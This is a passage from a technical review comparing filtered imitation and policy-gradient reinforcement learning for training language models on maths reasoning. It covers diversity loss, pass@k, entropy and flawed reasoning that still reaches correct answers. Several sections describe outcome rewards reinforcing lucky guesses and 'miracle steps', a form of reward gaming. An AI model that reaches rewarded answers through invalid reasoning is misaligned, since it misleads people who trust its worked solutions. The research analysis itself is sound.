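| RAFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning that rejects already likely paths | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 26% |
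| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 26% |

The KL penalty keeps the hard share nearly unchanged, roughly as expected from the formula for $p^*$, but the model still takes an invalid path more than a third of the time.

RAFT's poor result may not apply to ordinary RAFT, which treats the samples as fixed data. Bu and colleagues instead differentiate the imitation objective through the sampling as well as through the log-probability. This adds a factor of $1+\log p$ to the gradient, which they argue makes RAFT favour easy paths even more than REINFORCE does. Without this factor, RAFT with one small step per fresh batch should behave like REINFORCE, and RAFT trained to convergence on each batch should preserve the proportions much better.

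The model's second assumption, which affects all the methods, is that a path's chance of being correct on a given instance is proportional to how likely the path already was. Easy paths therefore earn more reward on average, and part of the squeeze is a sensible response to reward. The three-trace example shows the squeeze more cleanly because its rare trace is always correct and still loses probability.

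### Negative samples, clipping and the number of updates

Negative samples do not change the average direction of the policy gradient when the samples are fresh. A fixed baseline cancels out of the average. Scoring failures at −1 with no baseline, as Xiong and colleagues do, gives an average gradient of exactly $2\nabla_\theta P$, which has the same direction as $\nabla_\theta P$ and twice the length.

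Failures matter much more when a developer reuses old samples. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so an objective that rewards lowering $\log p_\theta$ on a stored failure can keep improving indefinitely as that text's probability approaches zero, with unpredictable effects on everything else the model writes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that filtered methods such as STaR and ReST-EM are stable because they discard failures, which gives the objective an upper bound.

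PPO's clipping also addresses this problem. It has no effect if each batch is used for only one update, because PPO then reduces to REINFORCE. When a batch is reused with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that starts at probability 0.01 gets no further encouragement once it reaches 0.012. Imitation has no such limit. If a token with probability 0.01 appears at the same point in every kept text, training to convergence moves its probability towards 1. One thorough round of imitation can therefore raise a rare token's probability far more than one batch of PPO.

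But clipping limits how much the model changes on each batch, not how much it changes in total, because each new batch sets a new starting point. If each batch allows a token's probability to change by a factor of 1.2, ten batches allow a factor of about 6. In its larger experiments, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained models for 1,000 steps, each starting where the last one ended and using 256 prompts with 16 fresh samples per prompt. ReST-EM runs for only a few rounds. STaR and ReST-EM also restart from the base model, which prevents changes from building up in the weights. Without restarts, nothing in the imitation loss keeps the model near the base model. *Agent Q* (2024) observes that the only limit on divergence in filtered fine-tuning is the number of training rounds, which acts implicitly.

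### Stricter filters

The mildness of exact filtering also depends on what the filter checks. Suppose a developer wants concise reasoning and, out of all the samples that pass, keeps only the shortest for each problem. This selects on the trace directly. If a fraction $f$ of the passing texts would survive an added test, the full cost becomes

$$\ln(1/P)+\ln(1/f)$$

For a test that only the terse trace passes, $f$ is 0.25 and the shift grows from 0.92 to 2.30 nats, more than twice the shift in the policy-gradient run to 99%.

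With 8 samples per problem, the change takes two rounds. In the first, the terse trace appears in 57% of batches and is kept whenever it appears, so it makes up 58% of the kept texts among problems with at least one passing trace, compared with 25% under the plain filter. In the second round, which starts from the model trained in the first, it makes up 99.9% of the kept texts. The plain filter would have changed nothing in the second round, because every answer was already right. A filter that ranks passing traces by length keeps changing the model as long as those traces differ in length.

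## Which method narrows the range of reasoning more?

The published comparisons disagree, largely because experimenters ran imitation differently. Some fitted the model to a large, fixed set of old samples, which in theory should keep correct solutions in their original proportions. Others took a small step on each fresh batch, which should narrow the model much as policy gradient does. Experimenters also measured different things, including the entropy of the next token, how much correct solutions vary in wording, how much they vary in their calculations, and pass@k. Some of these measures can rise while others fall in the same training run.

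### Expert iteration against PPO

An early comparison slightly favours imitation. Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They first fine-tuned each model on human solutions. PPO continued training from this fine-tuned model. Expert iteration used it only to generate the first set of samples, and each round of training started again from the pretrained model.

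| Training | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B | pass@96, 7B | pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |

Both methods improved accuracy (measured on a single greedy answer) and pass@96 together, so neither appears to have narrowed the model, though both started from a model that had already lost some variety through longer fine-tuning on human solutions. When Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on those solutions for half as long, its accuracy was only 36%, but its pass@96 was 76% and it produced 3.7 distinct correct solutions per question instead of 2.9. PPO from this less trained model reached a pass@96 of 80%, the same as expert iteration. The restart may therefore have helped expert iteration mainly by discarding the effects of too much fine-tuning on human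 solutions.

The advantage disappeared when there were no human solutions to start from. On GSM8K, the 7B model reached 31% accuracy with expert iteration and 32% with PPO, and pass@96 was 45% and 50%, respectively. For the 13B model, accuracy was 40% and 41%, and pass@96 was 83% with both methods.

Havrilla and colleagues also trained PPO with a KL penalty, which many recent training runs lack. Their coefficient was 0.05, fifty times the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, and they found the penalty critical for preventing collapse after the first hundred or so updates. Their results therefore provide little evidence about policy gradient without a penalty.

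They also counted distinct solutions after each round of expert iteration, once by exact wording and once by the sequence of calculations. Both counts rose for two rounds. The number of distinct calculation sequences then levelled off or fell slightly, while the 13B model's wording kept diversifying until, after four rounds, no two samples were worded alike.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, most with 150 million parameters, so they could track whole styles of solution. The pretraining data included up to three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format: a Python function, code between special tags, or ordinary prose. When they trained a model on GSM8K with PPO, it switched almost entirely to Python functions within one pass over the questions, and accuracy rose most during the same period. Pass@64 slipped towards the end of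 training. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, some prose solutions survived, pass@64 held steady, and final accuracy was about the same.

Models did not always converge on the format they had used most before PPO. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions as tagged code and 28% as Python functions, but it converged on Python functions. A similar model, pretrained on twice as much tagged code, converged on tagged code instead, although its Python functions had been more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell. A model with 1 billion parameters converged on prose, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than its Python functions. The initial probability of a format therefore only partly determines whether it survives. The outcome may also depend on how quickly the model improves within each format.

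Expert iteration changed the mixture much less. Zhao and colleagues drew 64 samples per question, removed duplicates and wrong answers, and ran three rounds, starting each round from the original pretrained model. The preference for Python functions grew only slightly. They suspect that the repeated restarts slowed the shift and suggest that training this way could help preserve diversity.

A simpler explanation, though, is that expert iteration also learned less. On a model whose pretraining data repeated the Python solutions eight times, PPO reached 60% accuracy and expert iteration stayed below 45%. A model that has learned less will usually have changed less in other ways too. Testing the authors' guess would require running expert iteration with and without restarts and comparing the two models at equal accuracy.

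### Imitation without restarts

Xiong and colleagues compared models that ended up about equally accurate. Their RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. Like GRPO, it draws four fresh samples per problem and continues from the current model, and it shares most of GRPO's settings. The main difference is that RAFT++ trains only on the correct samples. RAFT++ raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 23.6% to 56.1%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. LLaMA-3.2-3B started at 13.1% and reached 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO.

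In both models, token entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. KL divergence from the starting model also grew faster early in training, but this is weaker evidence of narrowing because RAFT++ was also learning faster then, and a model that has improved more has usually moved further from its starting point. RAFT++'s progress slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it.

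Xiong and colleagues think RAFT++ slowed because a low-entropy model rarely tries new lines of reasoning. They tested this on the LLaMA model by raising the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy stabilised, and the model did better late in training than with the original bound. This supports their explanation, although the wider bound also permits larger updates.

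RAFT++ reduced entropy faster than GRPO did, even though it never directly penalises a sample. This is strong evidence against the idea that imitation inherently narrows reasoning less. Theory also predicts this result if the protection against narrowing comes from restarts and fixed data, since RAFT++ has neither.

### How failed samples affect diversity

Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples help keep a model exploring, but the reason is not obvious. With fresh samples and a fixed baseline, penalising failures leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The larger imitation step is not a good explanation either, because AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels differences in overall gradient size.

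A likelier explanation is that GRPO and RAFT++ treat solved problems differently. Suppose a model always gets 17 × 6 right, half the time by splitting and half the time by rounding, and a developer draws four samples. All four pass, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. RAFT++ trains on all four samples, but only 37.5% of such batches contain two of each approach. If the split is three to one, an imitation step of size one on the logits raises the probability of the more frequent approach from 50% to 62%.

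Over many batches, these accidents favour each method equally often. But entropy is highest when the two methods are equally likely, so a shift toward either one lowers it. RAFT++ can therefore lose diversity on problems where there is nothing left to learn, and these problems become more common as training goes on. At a pass rate of 90%, two thirds of four-sample batches contain no failures.

Another experiment by Xiong and colleagues fits this account. Their plain REINFORCE also trains on problems where every sampled answer is correct. When they removed these problems and those where every answer was wrong, entropy was more stable and reward rose slightly.

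In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on successes and failures separately. Training only on failures improved pass@k over the base model for every k they tried, up to 256. Training only on successes improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k at large k. Penalizing failures has no effect on problems the model always solves, so it can't cause random drift there.

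Training on failures does not always help. With the LLaMA model, plain REINFORCE reached 24.2%, below RAFT++'s 27.6%. Dropping the problems on which every sample failed improved REINFORCE's training reward more than any other change tested. When all four samples for a problem fail, training on them lowers the probability of those four texts without raising that of any particular better one.

### Imitation of the shortest correct trace

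Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, got the opposite result from Xiong and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems and drew eight samples per problem. For GRPO, they used all eight samples and no KL penalty. For their version of RFT, they kept only the shortest correct sample and trained the model to reproduce it. They also tested this RFT with a KL penalty. They ran each version with three random seeds, for 187 updates.

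| Measure | RFT | RFT with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy (nats) | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Share of distinct three-word sequences, correct solutions only | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.436 |
| pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

Entropy rose in every RFT run and fell in every GRPO run. The count of distinct final answers moved the same way, but it mostly reflects accuracy. A GSM8K problem has one right answer, so a model that is wrong more often tends to give more distinct answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the share that were distinct was 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 and 0.892 for the two RFT versions, a gap of 2 to 3%.

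The three-word sequences are better evidence because they come only from correct solutions. GRPO's share was 15% lower than RFT's, and still 14% lower when Rath and colleagues cut all solutions to the same number of words. A logging error limited this measurement to two seeds. The measurement also compares the trained models only with each other, so we can't tell from it whether RFT increased variety or GRPO reduced it. Two phrasings of the same calculation also count as different, because the measurement is based on words.

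More importantly, RFT made the model worse. Both versions scored 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points below the starting model on GSM8K, while GRPO gained about 5 points. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, RFT scored about 3 points below the starting model when allowed up to four attempts per problem, and GRPO showed no significant change. RFT's higher diversity may therefore be a sign of weak learning. Developers want a model that solves more problems and can still solve them in several ways, and neither version of RFT produced one.

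### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Rath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7B and 3B | 1.5B |
| Problems | About 860,000, from school maths to olympiads | 1,500 of school maths |
| Samples per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Texts to imitate | Every correct sample | The shortest correct sample |
| Accuracy after imitation | More than doubled | Slightly lower |
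| Token entropy under imitation | Fell faster than under GRPO | Rose, while GRPO's fell |

Choosing the shortest sample probably matters a lot. In the earlier example, where the clear correct trace is three times as common as the terse one, training only on terse traces would at first make the two more equally common and so raise variety. Variety would fall only after the terse trace became the more common one, and a short training run could stop before that happened. The fall in accuracy also fits this explanation, since a model that learns to write shorter traces may start to skip steps it needs. RFT's correct solutions averaged 273 tokens at the end, compared with 296 for GRPO.

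The amount of training also differed greatly. Rath and colleagues went through their problems once, so RFT had at most 1,500 traces to learn from. By iteration 100, when RAFT++ slowed down, Xiong and colleagues had drawn about 410,000 samples. RFT's short run may help explain why it did not collapse, but it can't be the only reason, because the GRPO model lost entropy in an equally short run.

Model size explains less, because RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO at both 3B and 7B, and GRPO's effect on entropy doesn't follow size in any simple way. Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate reasoning models' traces. A model's earlier training may matter more than its size.

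The starting pass rate could also matter. Rath and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model solved in one to seven of eight samples, so their training set began with few problems that the model always solved. Imitation can cause random drift on such problems. RAFT++ did not screen problems this way and kept training on solved problems.

No study has tested any of these explanations separately. A useful test would repeat Rath and colleagues' experiment using every correct sample and continue until RFT matched GRPO's accuracy. Until then, Xiong and colleagues' results are the better guide to imitation that improves a model, because the accuracies they compared were nearly equal. Rath and colleagues' results are more useful as evidence about GRPO.

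Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) support the finding about GRPO in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. When they trained the same 1.5B model with GRPO on GSM8K, its token entropy fell substantially on GPQA, a set of hard science questions not used in training.

### What pass@k leaves out

In the table from Rath and colleagues, pass@8 and pass@32 barely differ between the three versions, although the correct solutions differ in variety by 15%. This follows from the definition. If a model has a pass rate $p$ on a problem, then

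$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and nothing in the formula depends on how the correct solutions divide up $p$. A model that uses one correct method 40% of the time has a pass@8 of 98%. So does a model that uses four correct methods 10% of the time each. Pass@k would not change if training turned the second model into the first.

An average of pass@k over many problems is a little more informative, because it depends on how pass rates vary between problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training changes the pass rates to 90% and 10%, pass@1 is still 50% but pass@8 drops to 78%. A fall in pass@k at large k therefore means the model now rarely or never solves some problems it used to solve occasionally. Losing a method can cause this if that method was the one that worked on those problems. If the remaining method works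 just as well on every problem, pass@k doesn't change.

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. According to Rath and colleagues, they found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when given a few attempts per problem, but that the base models overtook them when given tens to hundreds. The pattern held across six reinforcement-learning algorithms and several families of models with at least 7 billion parameters. It suggests that training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but left them unable to solve some that they had previously solved only rarely. The comparison is with the base models, so it does not show whether filtered imitation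 would have done better.

Later results confirm the pattern for some models but not others. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with GRPO and tested them on several benchmarks. The trained model scored below its starting point on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@64 averaged over five maths benchmarks. GRPO reduced it from 59.7% to 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but raised it from 68.4% to 69.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 63.5% to 65.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

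Ba and colleagues also show that an outcome reward does not have to reduce pass@k. They trained the same models with evolution strategies, a method that tests many slightly altered copies of a model and moves its weights towards the copies that score best. Using the same kind of answer check, this method raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting model's, though GRPO raised pass@1 more. The loss at large k therefore seems to come from how GRPO uses the reward.

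### Token entropy and variety of strategies

Token entropy can be just as misleading. It measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, averaged over the whole text, and most tokens have little to do with the choice of method. If a model chooses evenly between two methods at the first token of a 200-token solution and is certain of every token after that, its average entropy is 1/200, or 0.005 bits per token. A second model that always uses the same method, but picks evenly between two synonyms at 20 places in a solution of the same length, averages 0.1 bits per token, which is twenty times as high.

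Lochab and colleagues found a case of this mismatch. They measured what fraction of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution did not appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO and fell to 0.154 when they added an entropy bonus, meant to protect diversity, to the training objective. The mathematics in correct solutions had become more alike, but pass@k did not reflect this, since average pass@64 rose slightly in all three models they tested.

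Other results support this. Rath and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of their trained models until entropy matched the base model's, which narrowed the gap at large k but did not close it. Rath and colleagues also describe work by Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2026) in which a model trained on its own demonstrations had higher token entropy but lower pass@16 than one trained by reinforcement learning.

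Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT++ and GRPO by measuring token entropy and average accuracy. RAFT++ made the models' next-token predictions less uncertain, but these measurements don't show whether the models lost more reasoning methods under RAFT++ than under GRPO.

The variety of solution methods is harder to measure, and most current measures are rough. Park and colleagues compared the first 300 characters of each solution, on the grounds that the opening often determines the rest. In 16 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all the openings were different before training, but only 66% were after 580 steps of GRPO. This is the model whose average pass@64 had risen slightly. Repeated openings suggest repeated plans, although two solutions can begin identically and then diverge. Counting distinct sequences of calculations, as Havrilla and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring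 strategy, at least for arithmetic. It would be a good way to compare RAFT++ and GRPO models of equal accuracy.

### Changing the update to keep more solutions

Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO with three correct outputs. When all three started equally likely, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one. When one started out more likely than the others, it ended up with most of the probability.

Their remedy, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), leaves the total push on correct samples unchanged and shares it out differently. Among $n$ correct samples, sample $i$ gets the weight

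$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the sample's probability as a share of the total for the correct samples in the batch, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. Take a batch with three copies of a clear trace that has probability 0.30 and one copy of a terse trace that has probability 0.10. GRPO gives the clear trace 75% of the push. UCPO reduces this to 62.5% with $\tau=0.5$ and to 50% with $\tau=1$.

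| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

These are averages over five maths benchmarks. The gain at pass@64 is between 3 and 5 points, and only the smallest model lost much at pass@1. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues highlight, 10 points on AIME 2024, is three problems out of 30. The measure of distinct expressions rose from 0.182 to 0.215, which is better evidence that the model kept more ways of solving a problem.

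ReCo, the method of Park and colleagues, also gives less weight to responses that already have a high probability under the model, and it makes smaller updates at tokens where one choice is almost certain than at tokens where several are plausible. Compared with GRPO, it raised average pass@64 by 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 3.6 for the 7B version and 11.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama gain recovers most of the loss under GRPO, but ReCo's 57.5% is still below the untrained model's 59.7%. With ReCo, 95% of the openings stayed distinct, compared with 66% with GRPO.

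Both techniques change how policy gradient weights its samples. With filtered imitation, a developer can get a similar effect by removing near-duplicates from the dataset before training, as Yuan and colleagues did.

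## Does keeping only right answers keep only right reasoning?

No, because a trace can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. It gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the 16/64 example for derivations that work only by numerical coincidence. The filter keeps the trace, and the model then trains on all of it, including the crossed-out digits. Recomputing the arithmetic, as Yuan and colleagues did, wouldn't catch the mistake, since 16/64 does equal 1/4.

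Such a trace is a false positive of the filter. How common false positives are depends on how often bad reasoning gets lucky. Let $s$ be the share of samples with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a flawed one does. Among the traces that pass, the flawed share is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,\beta}{s\,\alpha+(1-s)\,\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, some made-up but plausible values give:

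| Problem | Sound traces ($s$) | Chance that a flawed trace passes ($\beta$) | Flawed share of kept traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Four options | 30% | 25% | 39% |
| Yes or no | 30% | 50% | 56% |
| Open answer, very hard | 2% | 1% | 35% |

In the first row, the filter cuts the flawed share from 70% to 11%. The last row shows that false positives can be common even when luck is rare, if sound solutions are rare too. This fits real data from the ProcessBench benchmark, where the share of invalid traces among those with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems, according to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025).

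### Human ratings of filtered reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the most direct measurement for filtered imitation, and one of the oldest, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and asked people to check its reasoning. Raters marked the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains such a step. The raters checked 200 correctly answered problems per model, and each problem received two ratings.

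All the "reinforcement learning" in this study is expert iteration, so the study compares one filter with another and provides no evidence about policy gradient. In each round, the model generated 96 traces per problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones they selected. Some runs started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting), others from a model fine-tuned on human solutions. The filter kept either the traces with the right final answer or the trace that a reward model scored highest. The reward model had learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right.

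At test time, the model again generated 96 traces. The researchers took either a random trace with the most common answer or one that the reward model rated highly.

| Start | Training filter | Selection at test time | Trace error (range) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Final answer | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
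| Human solutions | Final answer | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Few-shot prompt | Final answer | Reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Few-shot prompt | Reward model | Reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | Reward model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | Reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |

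The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. The low figure includes only traces in which both raters found a mistake, while the high figure includes those in which either did. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

The large differences are still informative. Filtering from few-shot prompts produced about as many right answers as training on human solutions, but with a trace error of 19.8% instead of 11.4%. In one trace from the few-shot run, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It reached the correct answer of 12 after writing that there are "2 days in a day". Filtering on final answers also didn't improve the reasoning of the model that started from human solutions. Its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change.

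Using the reward model to select solutions at test time cut the trace error of the model trained only on human solutions from 11.4% to 4.4%, with no further training. Using it as a training filter helped mainly when training started from a few-shot prompted model, where it lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% with the same selection at test time. When training started from the model trained on human solutions, the choice of filter made almost no difference (3.7% against 3.4%).

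Surprisingly, a network trained only on final answers can be good at spotting wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that the network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They also trained a reward model on human step labels and used it to pick the best of 96 candidates for every step. The result was no better, at 3.8%. But they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

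### Reasoning written to fit a known answer

STaR's hinted rationales weaken the filter further. The filter works because flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, which keeps $\beta$ small. When the prompt contains the answer, the model can end with it regardless of the reasoning before it, so $\beta$ rises towards 1. STaR also gives hints only on problems that the model has just failed, where sound reasoning is likely to be rare. If only 10% of hinted traces are sound and nearly all traces pass, sound or flawed, about 90% of the kept traces are flawed. Hints may raise the share of sound traces by helping the model find a real derivation, as knowing the answer often helps a student, but checking the final answer doesn't distinguish real derivations from invented ones.

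STaR removes the hint, which contains the correct answer, before training. If a trace jumps from a muddled step to the correct number, training on it teaches the model to make similar jumps on problems where it has no hint.

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that tasks where a guess is often right, such as yes-or-no decisions, lead to many poor rationales even in the ordinary loop, and they leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) shows the effect on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Training LLaMA 13B on all its rationales that reached the right answer did not meaningfully improve it, but the model did improve when a tool called LogicGuide constrained the reasoning it could write.

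It is harder to measure how much damage hints do. Uesato and colleagues call their final-answer filter a version of STaR, but they filtered samples generated without hints, so their 19.8% doesn't include any damage from hints. To measure that damage, raters would have to compare hinted and unhinted traces from the same model.

Leaving out the hints, as ReST-EM does, doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a model may have memorised the answer. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and an outcome reward, then sorted its false positives by type. Some contained what they call miracle steps, where the correct result appears abruptly after confused or invalid steps. When the model was asked to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 leading candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. This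 suggests memorisation, although they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

### Flawed steps after policy-gradient training

GRPO with an outcome reward uses the same check as the filter, so it rewards the same false positives. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless prove that it favours sound reasoning on average, provided that $\alpha>\beta$ and the group of samples is large. The average advantages are

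$$\text{sound: }\ \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{flawed: }\ \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the ordinary open-answer problem above, these come to +1.29 and −0.55.

This result is weaker than it looks. Filtered imitation also favours sound traces under the same condition, since it keeps 90% of them and only 5% of flawed ones, so the theorem does not distinguish policy gradient from filtered imitation. The average for flawed traces also combines those that fail with those that pass by luck. A flawed trace that passes gets +1.51, the same as a sound one that passes. Training therefore shifts probability from flawed traces that fail to flawed traces that pass, which raises $\beta$, and the pressure towards sound reasoning fades as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$. Wen and colleagues instead expect $\beta$ to fall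 during training, though they accept that GRPO may reinforce pretraining biases that happen to produce right answers.

They also measured the reasoning, with a stricter version of pass@k that counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each trace several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version in ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter count it stayed behind at every k up to 1,024. So at least some of the problems that base models seem to solve at large k, as in the results of Yue and colleagues, are ones they get right by luck. The difference was smaller on easier benchmarks, and training didn't improve results on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

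Two other groups measured how often correct answers came with flawed reasoning during training, and got different results from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flawed reasoning in about 30% of the base model's correct answers, and this share barely changed during GRPO-style training while accuracy rose. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the share fell from 26% before training to 8% after GRPO.

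Part of the disagreement may come from which problems each group counted. Ding and colleagues tracked the training problems and showed that flawed successes are most common on problems with a low pass rate. As a model improves, it starts to solve harder problems and produces new flawed successes there, so their overall share can stay level even if it falls on every problem. The 8% that Ye and colleagues report is for test benchmarks, so the drop from 26% may partly reflect a change of problems.

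The judges also differed, and automatic judges can be poor. Ding and colleagues note that many flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) found fewer errors in a small model's traces after GRPO, but its judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of the labelled responses.

A trace can also fail as reasoning by leaving steps out. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a second model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. On 17 of 40 puzzle-like tasks, the two answers matched less often after the model writing the traces was trained with reinforcement learning. In some matrix problems, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to high-level plans. A little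 supervised training on good traces beforehand largely prevented this, which fits the finding of Uesato and colleagues that a model's starting point strongly affects its reasoning.

### Do failed samples improve the reasoning?

Policy gradient and filtering can both reduce flawed reasoning, because flawed reasoning usually fails. Suppose that on a set of four-option questions, 40 of 100 traces are sound and correct and 60 are guesses, 15 of them lucky. With the 55% pass rate as the baseline, policy gradient gives a lucky guess +0.45 and an unlucky one −0.55. This averages −0.30 per guess, which discourages guessing. The filter never trains the model on a failure, but it keeps only 15 guesses among 55 traces, so their share falls from 60% to 27%. On new questions, most of the remaining guesses would fail again, and a second round of filtering would reduce their share to about 9%. On the old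 questions, a second round may do nothing, because the model may have learned which guesses were right. Policy gradient can't reduce guessing either once every sample passes.

Both methods encourage guessing when it beats the model's current pass rate. If a model solves only 10% of a set of four-option questions, random guesses will pass more often, about 25% of the time. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that GRPO also gives rare successes extra weight. A lone success among 16 samples gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Filtered imitation gives a lone success extra weight only if every solved problem has the same total weight in training.

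Lucky guesses can matter even for ordinary maths problems. About a quarter of the answers in the MATH training set are whole numbers between −10 and 10, and on those problems a random guess in that range is right once in 21 tries. When Wang and colleagues gave every success the same weight, a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 38.5% to 43.1% on benchmarks with few possible answers and stayed at about 30% on open-ended ones. We would expect this if GRPO had been rewarding guesses, though they measured only accuracy.

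The opposite worry is that policy gradient penalizes good steps in failed traces. Over many samples, though, a step that raises the chance of success still becomes more likely. A valid method that the model executes badly becomes less likely, but this happens under a filter too. Ye and colleagues tested a partial remedy. They used a process reward model, a network that scores each step, to drop correct traces with weak steps from GRPO's training batches. A second version also dropped failed traces with strong steps. Dropping those failed traces raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 51.7% for one model, but lowered it from 40.2% to 39.6% for another and from 25.4% to 22.7% for a third. Either penalizing good steps does little harm overall, or the step scores were too noisy to identify which failed traces to drop.

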